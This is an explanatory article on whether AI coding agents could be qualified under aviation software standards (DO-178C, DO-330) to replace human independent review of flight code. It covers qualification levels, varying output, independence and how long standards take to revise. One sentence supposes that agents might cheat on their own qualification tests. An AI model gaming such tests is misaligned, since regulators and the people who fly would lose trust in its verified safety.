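Most new aviation rules on AI concern AI that operates in an aircraft or helps the people who run it. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers machine learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA published a draft paper on more advanced automation, including operations with no human present, and took comments until 12 August. EUROCAE, which publishes aviation standards, is preparing ED-324 for aircraft products that contain AI. These documents mostly do not address whether a person must read ordinary code written by an agent, because such code puts no AI in the aircraft.

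A more relevant standard is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI and functional safety. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, its scope includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". The project was registered in May 2024, according to Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 22440-1*. ELISA (2026), a project that promotes Linux in safety-critical systems, reported that the standard was still a draft in June 2026, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix could give regulators a common test for coding agents, but they would still have to decide whether to accept it.

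The FAA also plans a new edition, AC 20-115E, of its circular on airborne software. The entry for it in RTCA's *FAA PMC Report* (2026) links it to guidance on off-the-shelf and open-source software but does not mention coding agents.

### How an agent could become an accepted reviewer

LDRA explains that under DO-178C, a qualified tool can replace human verification if it does an equivalent job. The committee behind DO-330, the companion standard on tools, wanted to encourage this. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* reports the committee's condition that tools be "at least as dependable as the manual processes that they are replacing".

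A maker of level A software that wanted an agent to review its code would have to take these steps:

1. Agree on a plan. The company tells the FAA or EASA which checks the agent would take over.
2. Work out the qualification level. Because a reviewing agent cannot insert a fault, it needs only TQL-5, the lowest level, if it replaces just the review. It needs TQL-4 if the company also uses its verdict to skip other checks, such as some of the tests.
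3. Define the job. The company writes down what the agent must detect and where its coverage ends.
4. Test the agent. The company shows that the agent meets this definition in the setting where engineers will use it.
5. Fix the version. The company records the exact version, because an upgrade may need a new qualification, and keeps a list of its known problems.

At TQL-5, the company doesn't have to show how the tool works inside, which was the main obstacle to qualifying an agent as a code generator. It is harder to define the agent's job in a way that can be tested. A team can test whether an agent reports every read past the end of a list, but not easily whether it would notice every possible departure from a requirement, because code can violate a requirement in too many ways.

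DO-330's condition also depends on how many faults today's inspectors of flight software miss, which no one has measured. The trial with planted faults would measure this.

The reviewing agent would also have to be independent of the code's author. LDRA's summary of the official guidance recommends using different people or tools to write and check the code, so a second copy of the model that wrote it might satisfy the wording without being independent. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that the existing rules were not written for a non-human author whose checker may share its weaknesses.

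Using several dissimilar agents might help, since DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an alternative way to qualify. But Pothon found no definition of how much difference this would make, and experts in an industry forum could not agree on it.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041* (2024), an unofficial explanation of DO-330, says a tool's developers should not write its validation tests at the two strictest tool qualification levels, TQL-1 and TQL-2. A reviewing agent would need only TQL-4 or TQL-5, so its supplier could write the tests that qualify it. A regulator worried about agents that cheat might want someone else to write those tests.

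The car and medical device industries have similar routes. Under ISO 26262, a car maker considers whether a tool's mistake could lead to a dangerous fault and whether later checks would probably catch the mistake. If they would, the tool needs no qualification. Medical device makers must validate the software they use in their quality systems in proportion to the risk. In both industries, an agent would be easiest to accept where other strong checks remain.

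### What a tool with varying output would have to show

A coding agent that reviews the same change twice may report different problems. DO-178B let companies qualify only tools with repeatable output, but FAA guidance from 2003 interpreted this to allow varying output if the company showed that every possible variation was correct. Tools that affected the final program in the aircraft still had to give identical results. This distinction favours an agent that reviews code over one that writes it.

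A reviewer's results would be "correct" if it caught the fault every time, whatever else its reports contained. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of a certain kind, a company would need it to catch about 3,000 such faults in a row (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). The faults would have to be different from each other and typical of real ones, since catching the same ten faults 300 times each would be little evidence that the agent could catch an eleventh.

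Human reviewers also vary. Two engineers will often notice different things in the same code, and the same engineer may do worse on a Friday afternoon. DO-178C allows for this variation because it treats a review as a matter of judgment and calls for repeatable evidence only from an analysis. A company must qualify a tool that replaces a reviewer, but human reviewers don't have to find 3,000 planted faults before they can review code. Regulators could defend this difference because a flaw in a widely used agent would affect every company that relied on it.

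### How long earlier revisions took

DO-178B dates from December 1992. In December 2004, according to *DO-178C/ED-12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), the American and European standards bodies approved a committee to revise it. They published DO-178C seven years later, and the FAA did not recognise it in a circular until July 2013. If a committee on coding agents started now and both steps took as long, it would finish in late 2033 and the FAA would recognise the result in 2035.

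Other industries have been about as slow. ISO 26262 appeared in 2011 and its second edition in 2018. The railway standard EN 50716 replaced its main predecessor in 2023, after 12 years, and 20 years separated the first two editions of IEC 60880. Old rules can also stay in use after they are replaced. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies with established DO-178B processes keep using them for new software under certain conditions.

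A single company could adopt a new method much faster, because it wouldn't need a committee to rewrite the standard. The circular describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the law, so an aircraft maker can propose another method. It would have to persuade the regulator that the method gives enough assurance.

### Slow fixes and past accidents

People who want the rules to change can argue that delay is dangerous too, because aircraft keep flying with old software until an update arrives. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed requiring operators of certain aircraft to update the software for the electronic controls of both engines. The proposal followed a 2025 order and was open for public comment until April.

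However, the FAA did not attribute the wait to code review, and much of it may have come from designing the fix, consulting the public and scheduling the work. Under the circular, companies analyse what each change affects and repeat only the checks it calls for. Agents could speed up that work even if people still read the code.

Whether a faster fix saves lives depends on how often haste introduces a new fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in a drug pump kills one patient a month and a bad fix would kill ten before anyone noticed. If independent human review delays the fix by two weeks, the delay causes half a death on average. The review is then worth the delay if it lowers the chance of a bad fix by more than 5 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 10). If agents had already reduced that chance to 1%, the review would cause more deaths than it prevented.

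The case for caution is that the rules are based on past failures. NASA's *SWE-060*, part of its handbook for software engineers, cites the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mix-up between metric and imperial units. It also describes a project that held too few inspections and found its faults late, when they were expensive to fix. The committee that revised DO-178B saw no need to make compliance harder, because it thought the standard already balanced effort and confidence well.

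Like the accidents described earlier, these lessons support independent checks but don't show that the checker must be human. A cautious regulator could first let agents replace human reviewers at the lower safety levels, where mistakes do less harm, and compare the agents' results with those of human reviewers before allowing the change at higher levels.

### The decision that would settle it

The decisive ruling in aviation would be on whether a qualified agent can carry out the independent review of level A source code without a person reading it. Approval at level C would settle little, since programmers may already check their own code at that level. Approval for one aircraft would show that regulators can accept such a review, but other companies could not count on the same treatment until the FAA or EASA published a general policy, perhaps in a future edition of the circular.

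If either agency refused because the agent missed too many faults, the company could try again with a better agent. If the agency refused because it held that only a person can provide independence, no agent could qualify, and human review of the most safety-critical flight software would continue until the policy changed.
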